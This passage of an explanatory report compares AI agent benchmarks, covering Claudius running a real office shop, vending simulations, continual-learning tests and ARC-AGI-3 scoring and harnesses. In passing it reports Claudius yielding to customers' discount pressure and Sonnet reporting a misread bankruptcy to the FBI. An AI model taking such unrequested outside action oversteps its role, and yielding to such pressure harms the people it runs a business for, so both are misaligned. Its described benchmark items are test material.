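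The models, tools, instructions and customers all changed during overlapping periods, and the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. People also did much of the learning between the phases. Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed that Claudius sold goods below cost, worked out why, and changed what it could see and what it had to check. A human manager who had lost money on the cubes would be expected to make those changes herself.

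The experiment still grew into a business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales (not profits). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), the office vending machine led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

### Why success in the simulation didn't carry over

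Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting money on average in the first Vending-Bench, but its successor lost money in the real shop. One reason is that the simulated customers followed a formula and couldn't negotiate. If the price was too high, they didn't buy, and the model could sell more only by choosing better products and prices. In the real shop, an Anthropic employee could ask for a discount, claim that a colleague had received one, and ask again the next day. Training a model to be helpful pushes it to agree each time, and Anthropic suspected that this training led to many of the bad deals.

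The real shop also produced events that no one had thought to simulate, such as the onion contract and the disputed election. Vending-Bench 2 includes refund demands and dishonest suppliers partly because of what Andon Labs learned from real machines. But its designers can only add problems they have thought of, and customers in an office can keep creating new ones.

Claudius also didn't reliably keep what it had learned. One employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

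The real shop was harder to run than most, however, because many of its customers were AI researchers who enjoyed making the agent misbehave. Anthropic valued their attempts as a test. No person ran the same shop for the same customers, so Project Vend has no human baseline. An ordinary manager would almost certainly have accepted $100 for the $15 soft drinks, but might have struggled with some of the other pranks.

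### A good final balance after a bad year

The final balance is a poor measure of how a business performed during the year. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AHA-VENDING, a simulation inspired by Vending-Bench. The paper also tests learning from puzzles and worked examples. A vending run ends after 365 days, a total loss of $500, or 20 days without a successful order. For each decision, the agent sees its instructions, the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps.

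Let $p(d)$ be the total profit from the start of the year to the end of day $d$. Final profit is $p(365)$. Time-averaged profit is

$$A = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{d=1}^{365} p(d),$$

the average height of the running total over the year. An agent that earned money at a steady rate and finished at $495 would have a time average of about $248. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, finished at $495 with a time average of −$10. This doesn't mean that it lost $10 a day. For much of the year its running total was below zero.

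The table gives averages over five runs in the version without special incidents.

| Model | Final profit | Time-averaged profit | Daily profit, first 90 days | Daily profit, last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5,530 | $2,634 | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2,643 | $1,237 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $1,972 | $1,192 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | $495 | −$10 | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

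Doubao kept buying products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three runs it eventually found a workable way to stock the machine and recovered, and in the other two it went bankrupt. If the bankrupt runs ended at about −$500, the other three must have finished at about $1,160 on average. Cheng and colleagues carry a bankrupt run's loss forward to the end of the year, which lowers the overall time average. But even if both bankrupt runs had stood at −$500 all year, the time average of the other three would be only about $317, compared with $580 for steady growth to $1,160, which means they recovered late.

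Kimi K2.6, by contrast, found a profitable routine early, but then waited more and stocked less, and its daily profit fell by half. When Cheng and colleagues added phishing emails, refunds, machine faults and delivery delays, Doubao went bankrupt in all five runs, while GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed every run with average profits of more than $2,800.

A short program can do much of this work. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared five models with a rule-based program at running 20 simulated machines for 180 days. The program uses a standard result from inventory theory. If a missed sale costs $c_u$ in lost profit and an unsold item costs $c_o$, the shop should hold enough stock to meet demand with probability $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$. For a snack that earns $1 if it sells and loses 25 cents if it doesn't, that is 80%. The program re-estimates demand from the last 30 days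 of sales and tests small price changes, so it learns in a narrow way.

The program turned 40,000 yuan into about 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, averaging 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Managing stock in a simulator with fixed rules apparently doesn't require general intelligence, though the program couldn't have answered messages from Claudius's customers.

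### Memory, judgement and tools

A failure is one of memory if the agent once had the information it needed but had lost it, or didn't look it up, when it mattered. It is a failure of judgement if the agent had the information in front of it and still chose badly, and a failure of tools if the harness never supplied the information or a practical way to act on it.

Claudius showed poor judgement when it turned down $100 for the soft drinks, since the offer was in the message and a web search would have found the cost. Its pricing of the tungsten cubes was a problem of both judgement and tools. It could have checked the cost before quoting a price, but its early inventory system didn't keep the purchase price in view. Sonnet misjudged a delivery and misread the bankruptcy rule, which led to its report to the FBI. AHA-VENDING's window of eight recent steps may have made it harder for Doubao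 to remember which products didn't fit, but other models did well with the same window.

The return of the discount codes looks like a failure of memory, though Claudius may have had its new policy in its context and given in to the next customer anyway. The shop's full history was too long for that context, and Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial problems in the first phase. Putting the policy in the context before every price quote would help distinguish the two explanations, because forgetting could not explain any discounts the model still gave. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts in the second phase, but the model had also changed and customers were pushing less.

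Something similar happened in AutoVend, even though the agent had a notebook that persisted throughout the run. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way. Having a notebook doesn't guarantee that an agent will record a lesson or look it up. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one.

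## Learning a job over successive assignments

An agent that earns more in December than in January may have learned about its customers, or December may be a better month. To tell which, a researcher has to give the agent the same assignment with and without its earlier experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) makes this comparison in six kinds of work, from repairing software to forecasting furniture sales. In each, an agent does 12 to 120 related assignments in a row, and what it learns in the early ones can help with the later ones.

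### A database with disguised names

One of the jobs is to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews, such as how many purchases of electronics were verified. The database covers electronics, office products and musical instruments. Nobody tells the agent how it is laid out, and the table and column names are hard to interpret. For example, reviews of electronics are in a table called `g2_reviews`, and a column called `vrf` records whether the purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Some columns are decoys, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

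Before answering each question, the agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries to the database. If it uses $q$ queries and answers correctly, it scores

$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15},$$

and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that already knows about `g2_reviews` and `vrf` can answer the question about verified purchases with one query. An agent that starts from nothing needs two or three to find the right table and column. The saving is small for one question, but the same facts are useful again and again. Asawa and colleagues disguised the names so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training.

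After question 20 the layout changes, as if the company had moved its data to a new system. Current electronics prices are in a new column, but the old column still holds the old prices. The dates of musical instrument reviews are now split into years and months, and 30% of the original timestamps are missing. An agent that keeps using what it learned earlier may therefore get a plausible but wrong number. It has to notice the change and replace only the knowledge that no longer applies.

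### Normalised gain

The average score over the 40 questions reflects both what the model could do at the start and what it picked up on the way. To isolate the second part, Asawa and colleagues ran each system again with no memory, so that every question was its first. They then calculated the normalised gain,

$$\hat g = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without memory}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without memory}}.$$

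If an agent averages 0.55 with memory and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0, its gain is $0.15/0.60$, or 25%. This means memory closed a quarter of the gap between the agent's score without memory and a perfect score. Education researchers have used the same measure for physics courses, where students also start at different levels.

The best result on the database task shows why the starting level matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.55 using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same score as in the example. But it averaged only about 0.21 without memory, so its gain was 43.6%.

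Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context and no other memory had the highest average gain across all six jobs, at 25.4%. This setup's gain on each job can also be calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Job | What an agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a furniture retailer's sales | Growth rates and price effects | 70.9% |
| Querying the database | Layout and units | 25.3% |
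| Monitoring radio channels | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24.0% |
| Repairing two Python libraries | Where the relevant code and tests are | 22.6% |
| Estimating patients' survival | Which traits matter across five studies | 6.9% |
| Playing poker | Each opponent's fixed habits | 2.8% |

The sales job, with a gain of 70.9%, accounts for nearly half of the headline figure, and the other five jobs average 16.3%. In the sales job, the agent receives one year of data from one of three stores each year, and the retailer discards the older data. An agent with memory can build up several years of figures from all three stores, while an agent without memory has to forecast from a single year at a single store. Much of the sales gain may therefore come from keeping old data, which is useful at work but isn't what people usually mean by learning a job. The gain at poker was too noisy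 to distinguish from zero.

### Full history against selected memories

The benchmark tested three of the systems that developers have built to choose what an agent should remember. With GPT-5.4 as the model each time, keeping the full history produced a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model updated itself and 8.6% for ACE, which revises a playbook of lessons after each assignment. ACE cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the full history.

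Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, but their results show this clearly only for the notepad and ACE. Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2%, about the same as the full history. It scored lower on a second measure, which compares every system with the same fixed starting point (15.1% against 20.1%), but the uncertainty was larger than the difference. On the database task alone, Mem0 scored higher than the full history.

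A poor memory can also be worse than none. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets, and the usual unit for winnings) without any memory, but only 115 with a notepad.

The notepad probably did poorly because the model has to decide what will matter before it sees the later assignments. Keeping the full history avoids this decision, but an employee's first year would produce far more text than fits in a context window, so the advantage may not last beyond short jobs.

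The comparison covers only systems with fixed weights. Its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, gained 19.5%, less than the older Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model doesn't necessarily learn more on the job. In July 2026, the top gain on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page was slightly lower, at 24.1%, shared by Claude Code and the full history. Snorkel AI is a data company whose staff helped build the benchmark.

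### Changing a belief too little or too much

According to Asawa and colleagues, agents commonly held on to false beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and its two detailed examples show other failures.

In one case, an agent forecasting furniture sales concluded that its last forecast for king-size bed frames in New York was too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. A year later it concluded that this new forecast was too low, and predicted that sales would grow from 321 to 580. The agent had given one round of feedback more weight than everything it knew about long-run demand.

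In the other example, from the survival job, the agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the current study lacked the measurements that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had contained relevant measurements, but the agent dismissed the 28 groups as belonging to a different study and submitted the same estimates for all of them, which earned it almost nothing.

Researchers describe this problem as a trade-off between stability, keeping and reusing what one knows, and plasticity, learning new things. An agent that revises its beliefs after every disappointing result will lose good knowledge, while one that rarely revises them will keep using outdated information, such as an old price column.

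The benchmark divides each job into stretches with constant conditions, such as the questions before and after the database migration. On the first assignment of a stretch, an agent has only its older experience to go on, so any gain there counts as stability. Gain on the remaining assignments counts as plasticity. Each part is weighted by its share of the assignments, and the two add up to the normalised gain:

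$$\hat g = \hat g_{\text{stability}} + \hat g_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

This weighting limits how much stability can contribute to the gain. If the migration divides the database task into two stretches, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and the agent has no experience yet at question 1. Even a perfect score on question 21 would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the gain. A system whose plasticity exceeds its stability is therefore not necessarily bad at retaining what it learned. Comparisons between systems are more informative. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. The full history and Claude Code adapted fastest, while GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability.

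The measure also doesn't test forgetting in the usual sense, since in the first assignment after a change an agent must apply old knowledge under new conditions. The poker job comes closer, because two opponents return after an absence. One of them, who calls every bet, plays hands 1 to 20 and 51 to 60, so a player who remembers him should do well as soon as he returns.

### The Continual Learning Exam

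The assignments in Continual Learning Bench are fairly uniform, whereas a real job gets harder and each piece of work builds on the last. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) is designed to reproduce that progression with 120 job ladders from 89 professional roles. More than 50 professionals wrote the ladders, drawing on their own work. Each ladder has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next.

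In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. At level 1 it compares this version with the latest one and lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips. At level 2 the head of firmware asks whether a counter in the chip can be trusted, and the agent measures its errors in a simulation. The team then decides to keep the old design, so at level 3 the agent adapts the fixes to it and shows that nothing else has changed. Level 4 is a security review. At level 5 the agent writes notices for customers about faults in two chips the company has already sold, one of which has an even older design.

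What carries over includes files, such as the list of fixes from level 1, and can include a way of using a tool, a colleague's preferences, a professional rule or a mistake to avoid. The agents work with 19 simulated applications, including email and Slack, and a record changed at one level stays changed at the next.

An AI grader checks each submission against a checklist written by the professionals, which has 27 items on average, and passes it only if it satisfies every item. The researchers ran the whole exam twice for each of 17 combinations of model and harness. In the first run, an agent had one attempt per level and got no explanation if it failed. In the second, it learned which category of the checklist it had failed, but not which item, and could revise its work once. If it still failed, the ladder ended and the remaining levels counted as failures. The model's weights stayed fixed,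 but an agent could keep its notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best. With feedback and revision, it passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 of the 120 ladders, compared with 42.2% of levels and 24 ladders without them. The median gain in levels passed across the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and went from 8 completed ladders to 23. The models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leaders in Epoch's test of its own staff's work.

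The harness made a large difference. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory may partly explain the gap, but harnesses also differ in how they use tools and check work.

### What an agent could score without learning

Suppose an agent learns nothing and passes every level it reaches with the same probability $p$. As with the required steps of a freelance project, it gets through the first $n$ levels with probability $p^n$, so the expected share of all levels passed is

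$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5},$$

and the share of ladders completed is $p^5$. For $p = 76.25\%$, these come to 47.7% and 25.8%. The first is exactly Opus 5's result, and the second is slightly above its 23.3%. The results without feedback fit even better, since a constant pass rate of 72.5% gives 42.2% of levels and 20.0% of ladders, as observed.

The table compares Opus 5's results in the run with feedback to a constant rate.

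| Level | Ladders passed up to this level | Pass rate among ladders that reached it | Ladders expected at a constant 76.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 86% | 92 |
| 2 | 68 | 66% | 70 |
| 3 | 47 | 69% | 53 |
| 4 | 40 | 85% | 41 |
| 5 | 28 | 70% | 31 |

The pass rates vary but show no steady rise. Opus 5 may still have improved, because the assignments get harder, with the average checklist growing from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. On the other hand, a mixture of easy and hard ladders can look like improvement, as it could in METR's data. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each level in half of the ladders and a 40% chance in the other half, its pass rate among surviving ladders would climb from 65% at level 1 to 88% at level 5 without any learning. *Continual Learning Exam* reports such a rise in the median pass rate across systems and warns against concluding that later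 levels are easier.

The headline score therefore can't separate learning from ability the model already had. Zhao, Tu and colleagues say that measuring the value of knowledge kept between ladders would take a matched comparison, in which the harness returns to its initial state before each ladder and everything else stays the same. They didn't run this comparison.

That comparison would still leave out learning within a ladder, where an agent needs some of its earlier files just to do the work. The exam could deal with this because it lets an agent start in the middle of a ladder with all the necessary files prepared for it, like a new employee taking over from a colleague. If an agent that had done levels 1 and 2 itself did better at level 3 than one that had only inherited the files, the difference would measure what the first agent had learned from doing the work.

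The improvement with feedback also isn't a clean measure of learning, because feedback came with a second attempt, which can succeed by luck. The results on level 1, which every system attempts in all 120 ladders, suggest that luck played a limited role. Opus 5 passed 95 first levels with one attempt and 103 with two. If its second attempts had been independent of its first, it would have passed about 115. Apparently, most of the levels it first failed contained something it couldn't do, even after it learned which part of the checklist was the problem.

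### Solved puzzles and worked examples

In Cheng and colleagues' vending simulation, an agent could finish with a good balance despite a bad year. They also ran two shorter tests that do compare agents with and without earlier experience.

One uses riddles in which a strange story has a hidden explanation. The agent can ask up to 20 questions, and a host that knows the solution gives yes-or-no or similarly short answers. In one story, *Waterweed*, the explanation involves a failed rescue, an object that a man mistook for something else, and a fisherman's remark that no waterweed grows in the river. A grader awards up to 70 points for the explanation and up to 30 for using few questions. No other story has this solution, but an agent that has seen it might learn to ask early whether an important object is what it seems.

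The test has seven stories, each in four languages. An agent works through six of them, and sees the solution and an example of good questioning for each, before it starts the seventh. The test then compares its score on the seventh story with its score on the same story without that experience.

| Model | Without earlier stories | After six earlier stories | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 |
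| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 |

Only Qwen's gain was clearly greater than zero. With just seven stories, the test can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more, so some of the smaller gains may be real. Gemini was the best at solving the riddles but learned little from the earlier ones, which could not be seen without the comparison.

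The agents did much better on the earlier stories, where they also received the opening of a model dialogue about each story. Qwen scored about 86 with the longest hints. Cheng and colleagues treat the drop in scores on later stories as a sign that agents depend on guidance. But the hints contain part of the solution, so we would expect even a good learner's scores to drop a lot without them.

The mathematics test has 50 problems in the style of Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The agent first attempts a problem. In one condition, it then receives the correct answer with an explanation and working code, and in another it receives only the answer. It then gets a new version of the problem that has different inputs but needs the same method.

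Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94.0% of the new versions when taught with an explanation and code, but 6.0% when given only the earlier question and answer. The figures were 78.0% and 34.0% for GPT-5.4, and 90.0% and zero for DeepSeek. Attempts that ended without an answer, including those that ran out of time, counted as wrong.

Any learner would show much of this difference, because an agent with working code can often succeed by changing the inputs, while an agent with only the answer has to invent the method. Comparing the answer with no teaching at all is more informative. On the 23 problems that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition, its accuracy was 56.5% with no teaching, 73.9% with the answer and 95.7% with the explanation and code. An agent can use the answer to check its program before running it on the new inputs, and GPT-5.4 seems to have benefited from this. With the answer, Qwen rose from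 zero to only 8.6% on its own set of 35 problems, although it had learned the most from the riddles, so how much an agent learns from experience apparently depends a great deal on the kind of experience.

Teaching by answer alone almost always failed when a problem chained together several computations, and no model solved more than 20% of the chains of any length. With explanations and code, Qwen solved seven of the ten five-step chains, which were the longest.

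### People have not taken these tests

None of the three benchmarks has a human baseline. The experts who reviewed Continual Learning Bench judged whether its jobs were realistic and whether experience would help. In the other two projects, people wrote or checked materials and tested the graders. The results are evidence that these agents learned little from experience, but they don't show whether people would have learned more.

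A person would also score below the maximum. In the database task, a score of 1.0 requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries. Since the answers are usually numbers stored in the database, even an analyst who knew the database perfectly would need about one query per question and would score 0.93. A full score in the software job requires repairing every fault in a single step. So a gain of 25.4% doesn't mean the agent learned a quarter of what a person would have learned.

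The Continual Learning Exam is strict in a different way, because one missed item fails a whole level. Someone who satisfied each item 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a level of average length only 76% of the time, about as often as Opus 5. The grader can also make mistakes, and in a check of 60 submissions its marks differed from people's on 23 of 732 items (3%). Even one wrong mark can turn a pass into a failure, and Zhao, Tu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would have changed.

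Measuring a person's normalised gain would require a different design, because researchers cannot erase an analyst's memory between questions. They could recruit 40 analysts to answer one database question each, and a few others to answer all 40. The analysts who answered one question would provide the score without memory, and those who answered all 40 would provide the score with it. Both groups would bring skills from earlier jobs, as the model brings its training, but because those skills would raise both scores, the formula would subtract them out.

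## Working out an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, comes with results from several hundred human players, unlike the tests of learning on the job, which no one has given to people. Players get no rules and have to learn each game by playing it. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released the games in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

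### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. It has to discover what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning.

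The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only very basic knowledge, for instance that objects persist and collide, and that some act with a purpose. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

The game tu93 is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a special harness that let it write and run code. Astra began with movement and wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat. It wrote a third program for the patrols, because a path that is clear now may be blocked a few moves later. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what appeared on the screen, to reveal wrong rules.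 The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so this run isn't a fair comparison with them, but it shows what a player has to learn.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}.$$

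An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

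In a six-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3+4)/21$, or 48%. An agent that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The same score can therefore mean slow play or unfinished games.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, since such a slow solution would earn less than 4% for the level. But an agent has to finish one level to reach the next, so the limit can keep it from reaching later levels that it might have played well.

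### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting for any special skill, and tested them in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for the final set only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they saw it.

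The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people in ten solved each one. It doesn't mean that any one person solved them all, or that an average person would score 100%. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, so selection partly explains the result.

The baseline also comes only from people who succeeded. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle player's count, or the third of four when the number of players is even. On the hardest levels, the baseline therefore reflects a smaller and probably better group. Suppose two people finish a six-level game and the other eight stop after level 3. The average score of the ten can't be higher than 43%, even though the game counts as one that humans can solve.

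The selection rule doesn't support Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. Still, failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so some people may have given up on games they could have solved.

### Six months of scores

The best system in a preview competition in summer 2025 was a small neural network, not a language model. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its method as an informed search that explored as many actions as possible to look for a win.

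Language models started much lower on the full set. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the middle successful player in April. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in the revised table, the highest score at the release.

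The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto reports 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and, in July, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the same kind of minimal harness.

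Several stronger models have appeared since. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover launches in October and November, but compare the models on other tests. One of these models may well have scored above 62.7%.

### What the second harness supplied

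Models such as Astra reason privately at length before they answer. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game gets too long, it also replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

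ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it should reason.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from the bottom row that the harness accounted for much of the score. Astra with no extra reasoning scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than Astra with maximum reasoning did in the Standard one. Without extra reasoning, there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from a better record of the game so far. Similarly, in Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 gained much more from its full history than from a notepad it had to write itself.

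The case for the higher score is that managing its own memory is part of what any competent system does. A person playing tu93 doesn't forget her plan after each step and reconstruct it from a note. OpenAI had already made this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level on ARC Prize's leaderboard, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. OpenAI put Sol's overall score with these settings at 38.3%. (That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, not three, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.)

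François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

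Before the release, researchers at Duke University had built a harness of the kind he rules out. It raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at zero on another, evidently because its strategies suited only some games. Another specialised harness cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), which describes it, argues that seeing what is on the grid is harder for models than planning, and that a model with the right view of the scene often needs fewer actions than people. But success on public games is weak evidence of how a harness would do on unfamiliar ones, because its designers can study the public games in advance.

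Astra scored 99.9% on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, and the features that raised its score contain no strategies for playing them. The Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember their last few moves without writing anything down. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how much Astra's score drops when it has to rely on its own notes.

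People no longer lead on this measure. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even after models learned to finish the games. Astra therefore more likely lost most of its points in the Standard harness by leaving games unfinished than by playing inefficiently.

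People were still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

In 2019, Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, being very good at chess is not in itself a sign of intelligence, because enough practice or enough built-in knowledge can produce skill in almost anything. A simplified version of his formula, averaged over many tasks, is

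$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalising is harder the more a task differs from those the system has already encountered. If two systems become equally good at a new game, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, but counting actions measures only the experience a player gains within the game. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games may need very few actions in a new one, even though its total experience is enormous. ARC Prize tries to control for this by keeping the test games secret and making them different from earlier video games and from each other. This makes solutions hard to memorise, but a developer can still generate its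 own games in the same format and train a model on them.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In an earlier ARC-AGI test, models received coloured grids as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names, although its prompt never said which number stood for which colour. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data.

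Similar doubts apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

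Astra's result leaves the same question open. Its low action counts show that it can learn the rules of a new game from little experience *of that game*, which is a substantial part of what Chollet's definition requires, but they can't show that it learns more efficiently than people when the earlier experience of both is included. A later section covers how much experience people need for particular skills. A more revealing test would use games in a very different format, created after Astra's training had ended. If Astra still needed fewer actions than people, practice on similar games would be a much less likely explanation.

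### One game at a time

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a sequence of experiences, because a player has to use the lessons of the early levels in the later ones. But the sequence usually lasts only minutes for a person, and a model's notes in the Standard harness last for only one game. The score therefore can't show whether playing forty-nine games would help a model play the fiftieth. ARC Prize could test this by letting an agent keep its notes across the whole set of games, played in random order, and comparing it with an agent that starts each game without notes from earlier ones.

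The human players could learn from one game to the next. They tried about nine games per session on average, so someone starting the ninth already knew that the first level would be easy and that later levels would build on it. This may have lowered the human action counts slightly. The model did not have this advantage unless its training had included similar games.

The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a win is easy to recognize. ARC Prize cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. A person who came back to tu93 a month later would probably remember that the patrols move, but Astra would have to discover this again unless someone had saved its files.

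## Research: proving theorems and choosing what to study

A mathematical proof is easy to check once someone has written out every step, just as success in the ARC games is easy to recognise, but finding the proof is much harder. A research mathematician usually studies for most of a decade after school before proving anything that other specialists care about, and mathematics at this level long seemed to depend on training that machines lacked.

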